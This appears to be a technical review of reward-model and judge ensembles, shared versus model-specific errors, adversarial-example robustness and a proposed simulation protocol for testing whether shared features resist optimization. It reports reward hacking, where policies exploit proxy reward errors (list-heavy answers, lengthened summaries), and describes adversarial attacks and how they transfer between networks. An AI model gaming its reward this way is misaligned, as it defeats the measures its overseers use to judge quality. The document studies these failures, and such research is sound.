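Outside a simulation, researchers usually measure error against a substitute for the truth, such as a stronger judge. Suppose the substitute is T + η, where η is its error, independent of everything else and with variance τ². Each network's apparent error is then c + uⱼ − η. Because η is the same for all the networks, it is indistinguishable from shared error, and the estimated variance of the average's error rises from v to v + τ². The networks' disagreement doesn't change, so researchers can't use it to detect this increase.

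Using two references with independent errors removes this bias. The researcher measures the average's error against each reference and takes the covariance of the two sets of measurements. The references' errors don't vary together, so they drop out of the covariance and leave v. Afrin and Shihab checked this with simulated errors for which v was 0.625. As the reference's noise variance rose from 0 to 1, the estimate from one reference rose from 0.62 to 1.63, while the estimate from two stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

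The correction depends on the references being independent of each other and of the models under test. If a reference shares the models' mistakes, the bias reverses and the estimate of shared error is too low. If the reference's error is exactly c, subtracting the reference from each network's output cancels c, and the shared error seems to vanish. A gold model that shares its proxies' mistakes could hide them in the same way. In a greenhouse, the stored temperature needs no correction, but the experimenter could add noise to it to test methods meant for real systems.

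### Tests on simulated and real evaluators

Afrin and Shihab first tested their bounds on simulated normal errors, using one to eight judges, 2 to 32 candidates and correlations between judges from 0 to 0.9. In all 120 combinations, the average overstatement was at most 56 percent of its bound, and the average loss in quality was at most 12 percent of its bound. This test checks the algebra and the code, but it doesn't show whether real errors behave like the simulated ones.

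With real reward models, going from one judge to a panel of four from three model families reduced the overstatement at 32 candidates from 1.19 to 0.80 with one answer generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The reference was another reward model, so its errors may be part of these figures. In a separate check, two possible reference models' rankings of answers to open-ended questions were weakly negatively correlated (−0.21), so at least one of them must have been a poor guide to quality on those questions.

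A third audit avoided the problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each question, and all 31 possible panels drawn from five reward models scored them. On the 120 test questions, a perfect selector would have found a correct answer 37 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of all five reward models found one 10 percent of the time, about 3 points more than a single reward model did on average, and the interval for that gain barely excludes zero. Averaging also clearly reduced overstatement. More elaborate rules, including the method from *CARE*, chose correct answers about as often as the plain average. The test was narrow because only 3 percent of the language model's answers were correct.

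Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with known limits on the scores. It was valid for the mathematics questions but useless, because every bound was as wide as the scale allowed. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of answers the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. They calculate that a usable result would need about 100,000 pairs. Grading that many mathematics questions would take a lot of work, but a greenhouse program can generate that many pairs of days with little computation.

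### How much a panel's votes are worth

A common way to express shared error is as an effective number of models. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of J models, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the first example, ρ is 0.1, so ten networks are worth about 5.3 and no number of networks is worth more than 10.

For current language models, the figures are much lower. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question on average. Kohli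 treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. That answer may be debatable for some of the 51 questions, so here too the number of shared errors depends on the reference answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built from five smaller models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. The correlation between the errors of frontier and smaller models was only 0.07. Adding five smaller models to a panel of six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the panel's majority vote from 90.0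 percent to 91.5. On the same questions, the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3 percent, so the panel with the most independent errors isn't always the most accurate.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

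All these summaries can miss errors that only some of the models share. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference labels on pairs of answers where a group of judges with a known bias had supported the losing answer. As they reversed more labels, up to 20 percent, the majority's decisions became less reliable, but the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent. They recommend estimating accuracy and shared mistakes from a small set of trusted examples, which serves as an outside reference.

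The split into c and u also needs adjusting when only some of the networks share an error. Suppose five of ten greenhouse networks had a training objective that led them to rely on the lamp, giving all five the same error with a variance of 0.4. The average of the ten contains half of that error and so a quarter of its variance, or 0.1. Training more networks in the same proportions would not reduce that 0.1. The experimenter should therefore report the covariance of errors for every pair of networks, because a single average over all pairs can hide such groups.

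### Earlier experiments with reward-model ensembles

Before this theory, researchers had already tried ensembles as a defence against overoptimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adapted the experiment by Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five much smaller proxies. The proxies had the same training data and differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and in the order of the data. A search through up to 12,500 answers maximized one of three combined scores:

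- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement

The final gold score was up to about 30 percent higher than when the search used a single proxy. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters, the gain was up to about 75 percent. With these mislabelled comparisons, however, the gold score still rose and then fell when the plain mean was used, and only the two cautious rules prevented the decline. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty on KL divergence to prevent the decline completely.

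The decomposition helps explain these results. Mislabelled data made the five proxies disagree more, so there was more model-specific error to remove. When reinforcement learning maximized the plain mean, disagreement grew to two to three times its starting level, which suggests that the policy was exploiting individual proxies' errors. Both cautious rules counter this, but neither removes the shared error c, because the lowest of the readings T + c + uⱼ still contains c and the disagreement penalty does not depend on it.

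Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested models that differed more. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained each further to make five reward models. All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data. But when two reward models made from different language models were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, the picks differed more than half the time.

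On a summarization task, summaries chosen by searching with a single reward model beat the unoptimized model's summaries 85.3 percent of the time. The rate was 87.3 percent for ensembles whose members shared their original training and 90 percent for ensembles whose members differed from the start. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons. A second judge, not trained on that data, showed more decline under reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the first judge shared some of the ensemble's errors.

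Eisenstein and colleagues also found five ways of gaming the reward that even the more varied ensembles didn't prevent. For example, a chat assistant began to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original, while summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble favoured these changes. The researchers suggest that the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

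Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduced the compute an ensemble needs by giving one network three separate output layers and using the lowest of the three scores. In small tests, this design performed about as well as three complete reward models. This may be because a little variety removes most of the error that an ensemble can remove, or because the three complete models weren't very different to begin with.

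### Averaging models and choosing a shared feature

An ensemble averages away the separate errors of many models. The proposed test compares many networks to decide which feature is shared, then maximizes that feature in one network. Nothing is averaged in that step, so the error is still c + u₁, and the success of ensembles is not evidence for using shared features this way.

Choosing shared features can still favour those with a small Var(u). If two features both have Var(c) = 0.1, but Var(u) is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, the bound at 1,000 candidates is 1.66 for the first and 3.72 for the second. But the first feature is also much more accurate on ordinary days, so the proposed test, which only compares features of equal accuracy, would not compare these two.

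If two features are equally accurate, the decomposition gives no reason to prefer the shared one. Their errors have the same total variance, so the same bound applies to both whenever the errors meet its assumptions. Agreement may even be a disadvantage, because among equally accurate features, the ones that match best across networks are those whose errors are most widely shared. Suppose the temperature has a variance of 1 and each feature's error has a variance of 0.1, independent of the temperature. The correlation between the same feature in two networks is then (1 + Var(c))/1.1, where c is the shared part of the error. That is 0.91 if none of the error is shared and 1 if all of it is.

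The identification limit applies in full to shared features, because the number of networks that have a feature is a statistic computed from the networks' readings. If the experimenter chooses the feature before the search begins, the selection bound also applies, because putting all the weight on one network is a fixed choice of weights. The gains measured with ensembles don't carry over. An experimenter who averages a shared feature over all the networks that have it should report the result separately, because a model-specific feature has no counterparts to average. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models to make a single model. Its scores are generally not the average of the original models' scores, so the formula for v doesn't apply directly.

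If shared features do hold up better than equally accurate model-specific ones, the reason must be something that the variance on ordinary days doesn't measure. For example, model-specific errors might have heavier tails or grow faster once a search alters the readings.

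## Evidence on whether shared features are robust

Shared features might still hold up better than equally accurate model-specific ones once a search alters the readings. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them, even though their true class is the same. One example is the apple that a classifier labelled a toaster because of faint noise.

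The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image by gradient ascent on the network's error while keeping it within a distance ε of the original. The proxy score rises while the true score stays fixed, as when a search overwrites thermometer readings. An attack transfers if it also fools a network that the attacker didn't use to make it. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates attacked images during training and trains the network to classify them correctly. Training with a larger ε makes a network harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

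No study described here compares attacks on a shared feature with attacks on an equally accurate model-specific one, so the evidence is indirect. Much of it is also dated, since most of the experiments on photographs are from 2019 to 2023 and used small image classifiers.

### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the definitions that later work uses. Take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

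E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every input:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust, or brittle for short.

A greenhouse can contain both robust and non-robust features. Let y be +1 on warm days and −1 on cold ones. A large thermometer reads 2y plus normal noise with a variance of 1. A hundred weak instruments each read 0.2y plus independent normal noise with the same variance. An attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.5.

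| Feature | Usefulness | Days classified correctly | Usefulness under attack | Days correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large thermometer | 0.89 | 97.7% | 0.67 | 93.3% |
| Average of the faint instruments | 0.89 | 97.7% | −1.34 | 0.1% |
| Best combination of both | 0.94 | 99.8% | −0.35 | 14% |

The first two features are equally accurate on ordinary days, but the attack barely affects one and reverses the other. Training for accuracy alone favours the combination in the last row, so every well-trained network should use both. In this greenhouse, the experimenter could not tell whether a feature is robust from the fact that networks share it.

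Robustness in this sense also doesn't guarantee that a feature tracks the target. If the light meters respond strongly to the lamp, a small shift in their readings barely changes the lamp feature, so the feature is robust. A policy can still exploit it by switching on the lamp.

### Learning from mislabelled photographs

Ilyas and colleagues showed that real photographs contain brittle features that many networks can use. They used CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad classes. For each photograph, they picked a target class, altered the pixels slightly until a standard network assigned the photograph to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. They then trained new networks on this set and tested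 them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 percent. The last row is the most convincing, because the fixed rule makes the robust features misleading. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like would label real dogs "cat" too. The network's correct answers must therefore come from the brittle features that the attack added.

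These features came from one trained network, but other networks could learn them too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on photographs altered using a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The better an architecture learned from these photographs, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. The networks probably share brittle features, so an attack that changes those features in one network changes them in the others.

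This is strong evidence that sharing doesn't guarantee robustness, but networks don't share all their weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer between networks, and a network trained on them did not become a good classifier. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) found that universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images, transferred much less well than perturbations made for one image at a time. So some brittle features seem common to many networks, while others are closer to model-specific error.

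### Whether robust features are more widely shared

The best early evidence for the hypothesis comes from Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). They adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until the last internal layer of one network, the source network, responded almost as it did to a test photograph. The only features in the rebuilt image that reliably indicate the test photograph's class are ones that the source network uses. If a separately trained network also assigns the image to that class, it probably uses similar features.

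Springer and colleagues repeated this with source networks of different robustness. The table gives the accuracy of a standard network on the rebuilt images.

| Source network's ε in adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 58.3% | 51.9% |
| 1/16 | 79.9% | 76.3% |
| 1/4 | 75.1% | 63.4% |
| 1/2 | 69.2% | 54.6% |
| 1 | 56.3% | 47.2% |

The standard network could use a slightly robust network's features more easily than another standard network's. This advantage was gone at ε = 1, possibly because very robust networks don't use some features that other networks use. The first row also supports Ilyas and colleagues, since 58.3 percent is far above chance and a standard network's features are probably mostly brittle.

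The method may exaggerate the difference. Images rebuilt from a standard network still look much like the unrelated photograph that Springer and colleagues started from. The second network therefore receives a clear picture of one class with a faint trace of another, and may fail because the trace is faint, even if both networks use the same features.

Springer and colleagues also found that robust and brittle features overlap. A network trained to rely only on brittle features correctly classified 21 to 23 percent of the images rebuilt from robust CIFAR-10 networks, about twice the rate expected by chance. They suggest that many brittle features respond to small parts of a larger pattern, such as a cat's whiskers, that robust features detect as a whole.

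If robust features are widely shared, attacks on them should transfer well between networks. Consistent with this, attacks made on slightly robust networks fooled other architectures more often than attacks made on standard networks with the same perturbation limit. The difference was greatest for attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) confirmed this across a wide range of architectures. The result is mixed for anyone hoping to use shared features as targets, because the agreement between networks that makes a feature look trustworthy also lets one attack work on many of them.

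### Similarity when the features are separated

Scores that compare networks on ordinary photographs can overstate their similarity because features occur together. One network may recognize dogs by their ears and another by their fur, but most dog photographs show both, so the two networks respond alike. The same problem arises when temperature and lamp brightness rise and fall together.

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) addressed this by comparing networks on images rebuilt so that the features the source network uses are no longer accompanied by features it doesn't use. It found that different architectures were much less similar than researchers had thought, but became more similar as their robustness increased. *A better index of similarity*, by the same first author, adds that making one architecture more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture,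 however robust the other was.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, added a stricter test. For each photograph, they started from random pixels and searched for an image that one network represented in almost the same way. They then checked whether a second network also represented the two images alike. The networks all had the same architecture and differed only in their starting weights and whether they had adversarial training. Scores run from 0 to 1, with two scores given where the result depends on which network was used to find the images.

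| Comparison | Two standard networks | Two adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity on ordinary photographs | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on images that the first network cannot tell apart | 0.61 and 0.56 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| The same, with images chosen to make the second network disagree | 0.09 and 0.06 | 0.10 and 0.08 |

The first row alone would suggest that the standard pair is at least as similar as the robust pair, but the second row supports the idea that robust networks have more in common. In the last row, the search found images for both pairs that the first network represented like the original but the second represented very differently. This is an extreme case, because the search could change the pixels without limit. Even so, it shows that two networks can agree almost perfectly on images found without using the second network, yet hardly at all on images chosen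 to separate them. An experimenter who matches features on ordinary days, or even on randomly altered ones, could miss disagreements that a search would find.

These experiments mostly test whether robust features are shared, but the hypothesis requires shared features to be robust. Suppose a set of networks has 20 robust features and 80 brittle ones, and that 90 percent of the robust features and half of the brittle ones are shared. Then 18 of the 58 shared features (31 percent) are robust, compared with 2 of the 42 model-specific features (5 percent). A shared feature is much more likely to be robust than a model-specific one, but most shared features are brittle. The robust features in this example might also simply be more accurate than the brittle ones, and none of these experiments compared features of equal accuracy.

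### A retest with more datasets

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) checked whether robust networks converge, using four similarity measures instead of one, on three datasets: the full ImageNet with 1,000 classes, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10.

On the full ImageNet, networks' internal representations became more similar by all four measures as robustness increased. On ordinary photographs from the other two datasets, only the measure that compares which images each network places closest together had a significant relationship with robustness. On rebuilt images, similarity increased with robustness on all three datasets. The relationship therefore holds fairly generally for the features that networks use, but on ordinary photographs it depends on the dataset.

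On ordinary photographs, two robust networks chose the same class less often than two standard ones. Robust networks make more mistakes, which leaves more room for disagreement, but their agreement was still far below the maximum their accuracies allowed. The most robust ImageNet networks also disagreed on photographs they represented alike. By three of the four measures, their representations were slightly more similar on photographs where their answers differed than on those where their answers matched.

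Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which converts the representation into a class. When they replaced that layer and trained only the new one, the networks agreed more often than either the original robust networks or standard ones, although their accuracy fell. Two networks can therefore contain similar information and still compute different outputs from it.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that systems optimized for robustness can also share their remaining weaknesses, so an attack developed against one may work on others.

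### Changing the training objective

The results for and against the hypothesis may be compatible if they depend on how much the compared networks differ. Ilyas and colleagues varied the architecture, but all their networks learned to predict the labels of photographs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, varied the training objective as well. They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that don't need labels: contrastive learning (matching altered versions of the same image), masked image modelling (filling in hidden parts of an image) and diffusion training (removing noise from an image).

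Li and colleagues built one set of images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly brittle ones, both extracted from networks trained on labels. They trained a network on each set with each method, then fitted a simple classifier to each network's representation. To compare the methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by that of a network trained with the same method on the original photographs.

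On CIFAR-10, robust features achieved at least 79 percent of the usual accuracy under every method, while brittle features achieved as little as 31 percent. The contrast was sharper on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Brittle features achieved 65 percent of the usual accuracy when the new network trained on labels but only 14 percent with diffusion training. Robust features achieved 88 percent with labels and 86 percent with diffusion training.

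Attacks also transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained with different methods, even when the architecture was the same. So networks trained on one objective can share brittle features that are nearly useless to networks trained on another. A feature that reappears under several objectives is therefore more likely to be robust than one that reappears only with new starting weights or a new architecture.

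This is the most encouraging result for the hypothesis, but it has two limits. First, all four methods used the same photographs, so a cue that appears with an object in nearly every photograph could be useful to all of them. Second, features extracted from a robust network don't necessarily make another network robust. Under a strong attack, a network trained with labels on images rebuilt from robust features classified only 3.5 percent of images correctly, and a contrastive network trained on the same images classified 0.2 percent correctly. Robustness seems to depend on both the feature and how a network represents and uses it.

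### Attacks on planted features

Toy networks help explain adversarial vulnerability because their designers know every feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became easier to attack as they packed more features into each dimension. It also suggested that this packing, called superposition, might explain why attacks transfer between models.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained networks to reproduce 100 planted features after compressing them into 20 hidden units. To vary superposition, they changed how often each feature was active, since networks pack in more features when few are active at once. Across 30 of these networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks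 arranged features in opposing pairs. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In one example they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one.

The experiments on ResNet18, a real image classifier, could not control superposition, so they tested only whether more robust models have less of it. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the internal activity of more robust versions more easily, which suggests less superposition. The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is therefore much stronger for the toy networks.

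*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) uses planted features to study how attacks transfer between networks. As a simplified example, suppose a network has to pick the hottest of four heaters, A to D, but has only two internal units. One unit stores A's heat minus C's, and the other stores B's minus D's. If A gives off 0.6, B gives off 0.5 and the others are off, the network correctly picks A. An attacker who raises C to 0.2 lowers A's score to 0.4, so the network picks B although A is still the hottest. If a second network subtracts C from B instead, the same attack lowers B's score and the network still picks A. The attack transfers only if the second network combines the heaters in a similar way.

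In the experiments, each class had its own planted evidence, and the true class was the one with the most evidence in total. Stevinson and colleagues recomputed the true class after every attack and counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the true class did not. For a network with encoder W and class directions w, they proved that the most efficient attack from class j to class k changes the input in the direction

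δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The attacks that gradient descent found matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

They then changed how the planted features were correlated and measured transfer between 45 pairs of networks trained from different random seeds.

| Correlation between planted features | Arrangement in different networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
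| None | Varies freely | 5% |
| Features active in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| All features linked in a ring, so neighbours are often active together | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

Correlated features end up in positions where they interfere less with each other, so stronger correlations leave fewer possible arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues also proved that two networks whose representations differ only by a rotation have the same optimal attacks. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because one standard definition counts such representations as shared. By that definition, the networks in the last row share almost everything, including their vulnerability to attacks.

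However, sharing features did not make the networks vulnerable. When the networks had as many internal dimensions as classes, they represented the classes as perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. These networks' arrangements also match, since any set of perpendicular directions of equal length can be rotated onto any other. Agreement was therefore high in both settings, but attacks succeeded only when the networks had fewer dimensions than classes. The transfer rates also measure only whether two networks have the same weaknesses, not how easy each network is to fool.

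Stevinson and colleagues found the same mechanism in larger image classifiers when they forced the representation through a narrow layer. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's effect on the other classes well when the layer had two dimensions (correlation 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Networks trained from different seeds had similar patterns of overlap at every width. In networks with enough dimensions for their features, other causes probably account for most of the vulnerability to attack.

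### Strong and weak planted features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) comes closest to planting robust and brittle features directly. It used the same kind of network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 to make them strong and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. At each of four sparsity levels, Elimadi trained one network with standard training and another with adversarial training. A feature counted as dropped if the network gave it almost no weight.

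The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels of sparsity. Adversarial training can therefore remove brittle features and keep robust ones, as confirmed here by checking against the planted labels. This could also explain the earlier result that adversarial training reduces superposition, since a network with fewer features can store them with less overlap.

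The result is clean largely because of the settings. The attacks could change an input by a tenth of its average size, or about 0.9 for the sparsest data. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could erase or add one freely, while an active strong feature is at least 5.4 in the same data. Losing a strong feature also adds 900 times as much to the training loss as losing a weak one, because the loss squares errors and the strong features are 30 times as large. A smaller gap between strong and weak features would make the test harder.

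Elimadi did not compare shared with model-specific features, but the standard networks that kept all 100 features suggest what the result might be. If other training runs also kept all of them, every feature would be shared, and 70 percent would be brittle. Agreement between standard networks would then not help identify the robust features, but agreement between adversarially trained networks would identify them exactly.

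Even that success would not solve the decoy problem, because the experiment had no decoys. Its robust and brittle features differed only in signal strength. In a greenhouse where the light meters gave strong readings, the lamp would be one of the strong features, so adversarial training of this kind would probably keep it.

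## Running the full comparison

No published study appears to have run the whole test, from planting latents to optimizing both groups of features, so what follows is a proposed design.

### The closest existing studies

Gerasimov and colleagues sorted features by how many training runs share them, but they never maximized one.

Research on world models covers the optimization part of the comparison. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a planner searches for the actions with the best predicted result. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often two common planners settle on plans that score well only in the model's predictions. It also describes an earlier case from Boney and colleagues where the true return fell as planning went on while the predicted return stayed high. *DSReg* (2026) describes a method meant to give each hidden variable its own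 feature. In a test on images with eight known factors, the score for recovering individual factors rose from 0.625 to 0.958, and errors in control tasks fell. Neither study compares shared features with model-specific ones.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) includes misleading latents in its data-generating process and proves that a learner can recover the largest set of latents that are independent of the misleading variable. That guarantee doesn't help in the greenhouse, where the temperature isn't in that set because the lamp tracks it.

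*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) describes a theorem by Klindt and colleagues which shows that the choice of goal matters too. If a network recovers independent normal latents up to a rotation, and rotation doesn't change how a plan is scored, then the best plan is the same in the learned latents as in the true ones. Keeping the greenhouse close to a chosen temperature and humidity is such a goal because rotation preserves distances, but maximizing the temperature is not. The proposed test maximizes single features, which is the harder case.

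### Four groups of features

The experimenter sorts features by whether networks share them and by what they follow.

| | Follows the temperature | Follows something else |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | An average of the same thermometers in nearly every network | The lamp's brightness in nearly every network |
| Model-specific | An average of thermometers that only one network relies on | The speed of a fan in only one network |

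All four kinds must be equally accurate on ordinary days. To make the bottom right group possible, the designer can plant a dozen minor decoys, such as fan speed and the position of the vents, each with only a few instruments. Different networks may then pick up different decoys.

The program sets every latent independently, and the experimenter measures how much of a feature's variation each latent explains. One workable rule is to classify the feature as following temperature if temperature accounts for at least 80 percent of the explained variation, and as following something else if temperature accounts for at most 50 percent.

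Sorting features by whether different networks share them is harder. Two temperature features with independent errors of variance 0.1 have a correlation of 0.91 even on these specially generated days, so matching features by their values would leave the model-specific temperature group empty. The experimenter should instead shift each instrument slightly, list how much the feature changes each time, and compare the lists from different networks. The lists will show that two features averaging thermometers in different corners respond to none of the same instruments, although both follow the temperature.

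The shared lamp features are the most important group, because outside a greenhouse people can count how many models share a feature but can't see what it follows. Suppose that features following the temperature reach a true score of 3 under optimization and all others reach 1, whether or not networks share them. If 80 percent of shared features and 50 percent of model-specific ones follow the temperature, shared features average 2.6 and model-specific ones 2.0. Those averages alone would suggest that sharing is a good sign. If a stronger lamp reduced the 80 percent to 30, the shared average would fall to 1.6 and suggest the opposite. Only comparing shared with model-specific features within each column shows whether sharing carries any information beyond these percentages.

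Real models also agree for bad reasons. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of four language models was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions. Four of the six were genuine errors, and each came from a convention or rule of thumb the models shared. In one, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

### How the designer can decide the answer in advance

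If the designer measures the temperature with many good thermometers and the lamp with a few poor light meters, nearly every network will learn the temperature. The shared features will be the sound ones, and the results will support the hypothesis because of how the designer built the world. With many good light meters and poor thermometers, the results will contradict it for the same reason.

Experiments with planted features suggest that this danger is real. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that easily learned features lead to more consistent representations across training runs than hard ones do. A network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature had a representation very similar to that of a network trained on the easy one alone. How widely networks share a feature therefore partly reflects how easy it is to learn.

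The remedy is to vary the causes separately, for the decoys as well as the target. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) does something similar with images of handwritten digits, in which features that are easier to learn aren't always more reliable. The digit's shape determines the label. Its colour is easier to learn but usually less reliable, while small watermarks are highly predictive but require the network to memorize many arbitrary patterns.

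In the greenhouse, the designer can change the number of thermometers without changing the accuracy of their average, by making each one noisier.

| Thermometers averaged | Noise variance of each | Error variance of the average | Change to one reading that raises the average by 1 degree | Smallest total distance if all readings can change | The same distance in units of each thermometer's noise |
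|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 degree | 1 degree | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 degrees | 2 degrees | 3.2 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 16 degrees | 4 degrees | 3.2 |

Redundancy protects the feature from tampering as measured in the fourth and fifth columns, but makes no difference as measured in the last column, because noisier thermometers can move further without looking unusual. The experimenter therefore has to choose the unit before seeing any results.

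The designer can also vary whether networks share features. In some worlds, every network receives the same eight thermometers, so features will tend to be shared. In others, each network receives a different eight with the same noise, so features will tend to be model-specific. Features should be equally robust to optimization in both cases, because training a second network can't change the first. Sharing therefore doesn't make a feature robust, and is at most a sign of some other property that does.

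These worlds are still useful as a check, since a difference between them would reveal a mistake in the matching or scoring. Another check is a toy model on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site. It generates artificial activations for two models from features that the researchers have specified as shared or exclusive, so the correct matches are known. In the main comparison, all the networks should receive the same instruments and no further help in developing shared features.

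Within each world, the experimenter then compares features that match on three measures: accuracy on ordinary training days, variance, and the number of readings they use. For a feature that gives weight wᵢ to reading i, a reasonable count is

(Σ|wᵢ|)² / Σwᵢ²

which equals n if the feature weights n readings equally. If half the weight is on one thermometer and the other half is spread over ten, the count is 3.6 rather than 11.

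If shared features hold up better because they use more readings, matching on the number of readings hides the effect. The experimenter should therefore report a second comparison that matches only on accuracy and variance. If shared features do better only in that comparison, counting the readings in a single network would be an easier test than training forty. The experimenter should also measure and report the tails of the errors rather than match on them, because heavier tails are one of the few reasons to expect model-specific features to do worse.

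### A protocol

The numbers below are a proposal for small networks that each train in minutes.

1. Build 160 worlds. The temperature has 4 or 16 thermometers, the lamp has 4 or 16 light meters, and each set of instruments has low or high noise. That makes 16 kinds of world, with ten randomly generated examples of each.
2. Train 40 networks per world, varying architecture, objective, training days and random seed as described earlier, for 6,400 in total. They should be nonlinear. In a linear network, a feature's response to each instrument on ordinary days already determines what a search will do to it, so there would be little to discover.
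3. Find matched features for the four groups in each world, and report how many worlds supply all four. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a network may not use the features that a designer has planted, so some groups may be empty. Dropping those worlds without saying so would bias the result toward worlds in which the networks learned what the designer intended.
4. Optimize each feature with best-of-K selection, gradient ascent and a policy. K rises from 1 to 65,536 in steps of four. Gradient ascent moves the readings by up to eight units of noise. The policy takes between 1 and 32 actions, which include heating the air, changing the lamp or a minor decoy, and tampering with one instrument.
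5. Use one main outcome, the temperature gained after 16 actions as a share of the largest gain that any policy could achieve. The policy suits this best, because the other two optimizers can give equally accurate features the same true score.
6. Calculate the difference between shared and model-specific features in each world, separately for those that follow the temperature and those that don't. Then average over worlds.

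The last step treats the world as the unit of analysis. Forty networks form 780 pairs, but each network appears in 39 of them, so the pairs aren't independent observations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) derives error estimates that account for this dependence between pairs of sparse autoencoders. Features from the same world also share instruments and decoys, so their outcomes can be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, a hundred features provide about as much information as two independent ones.

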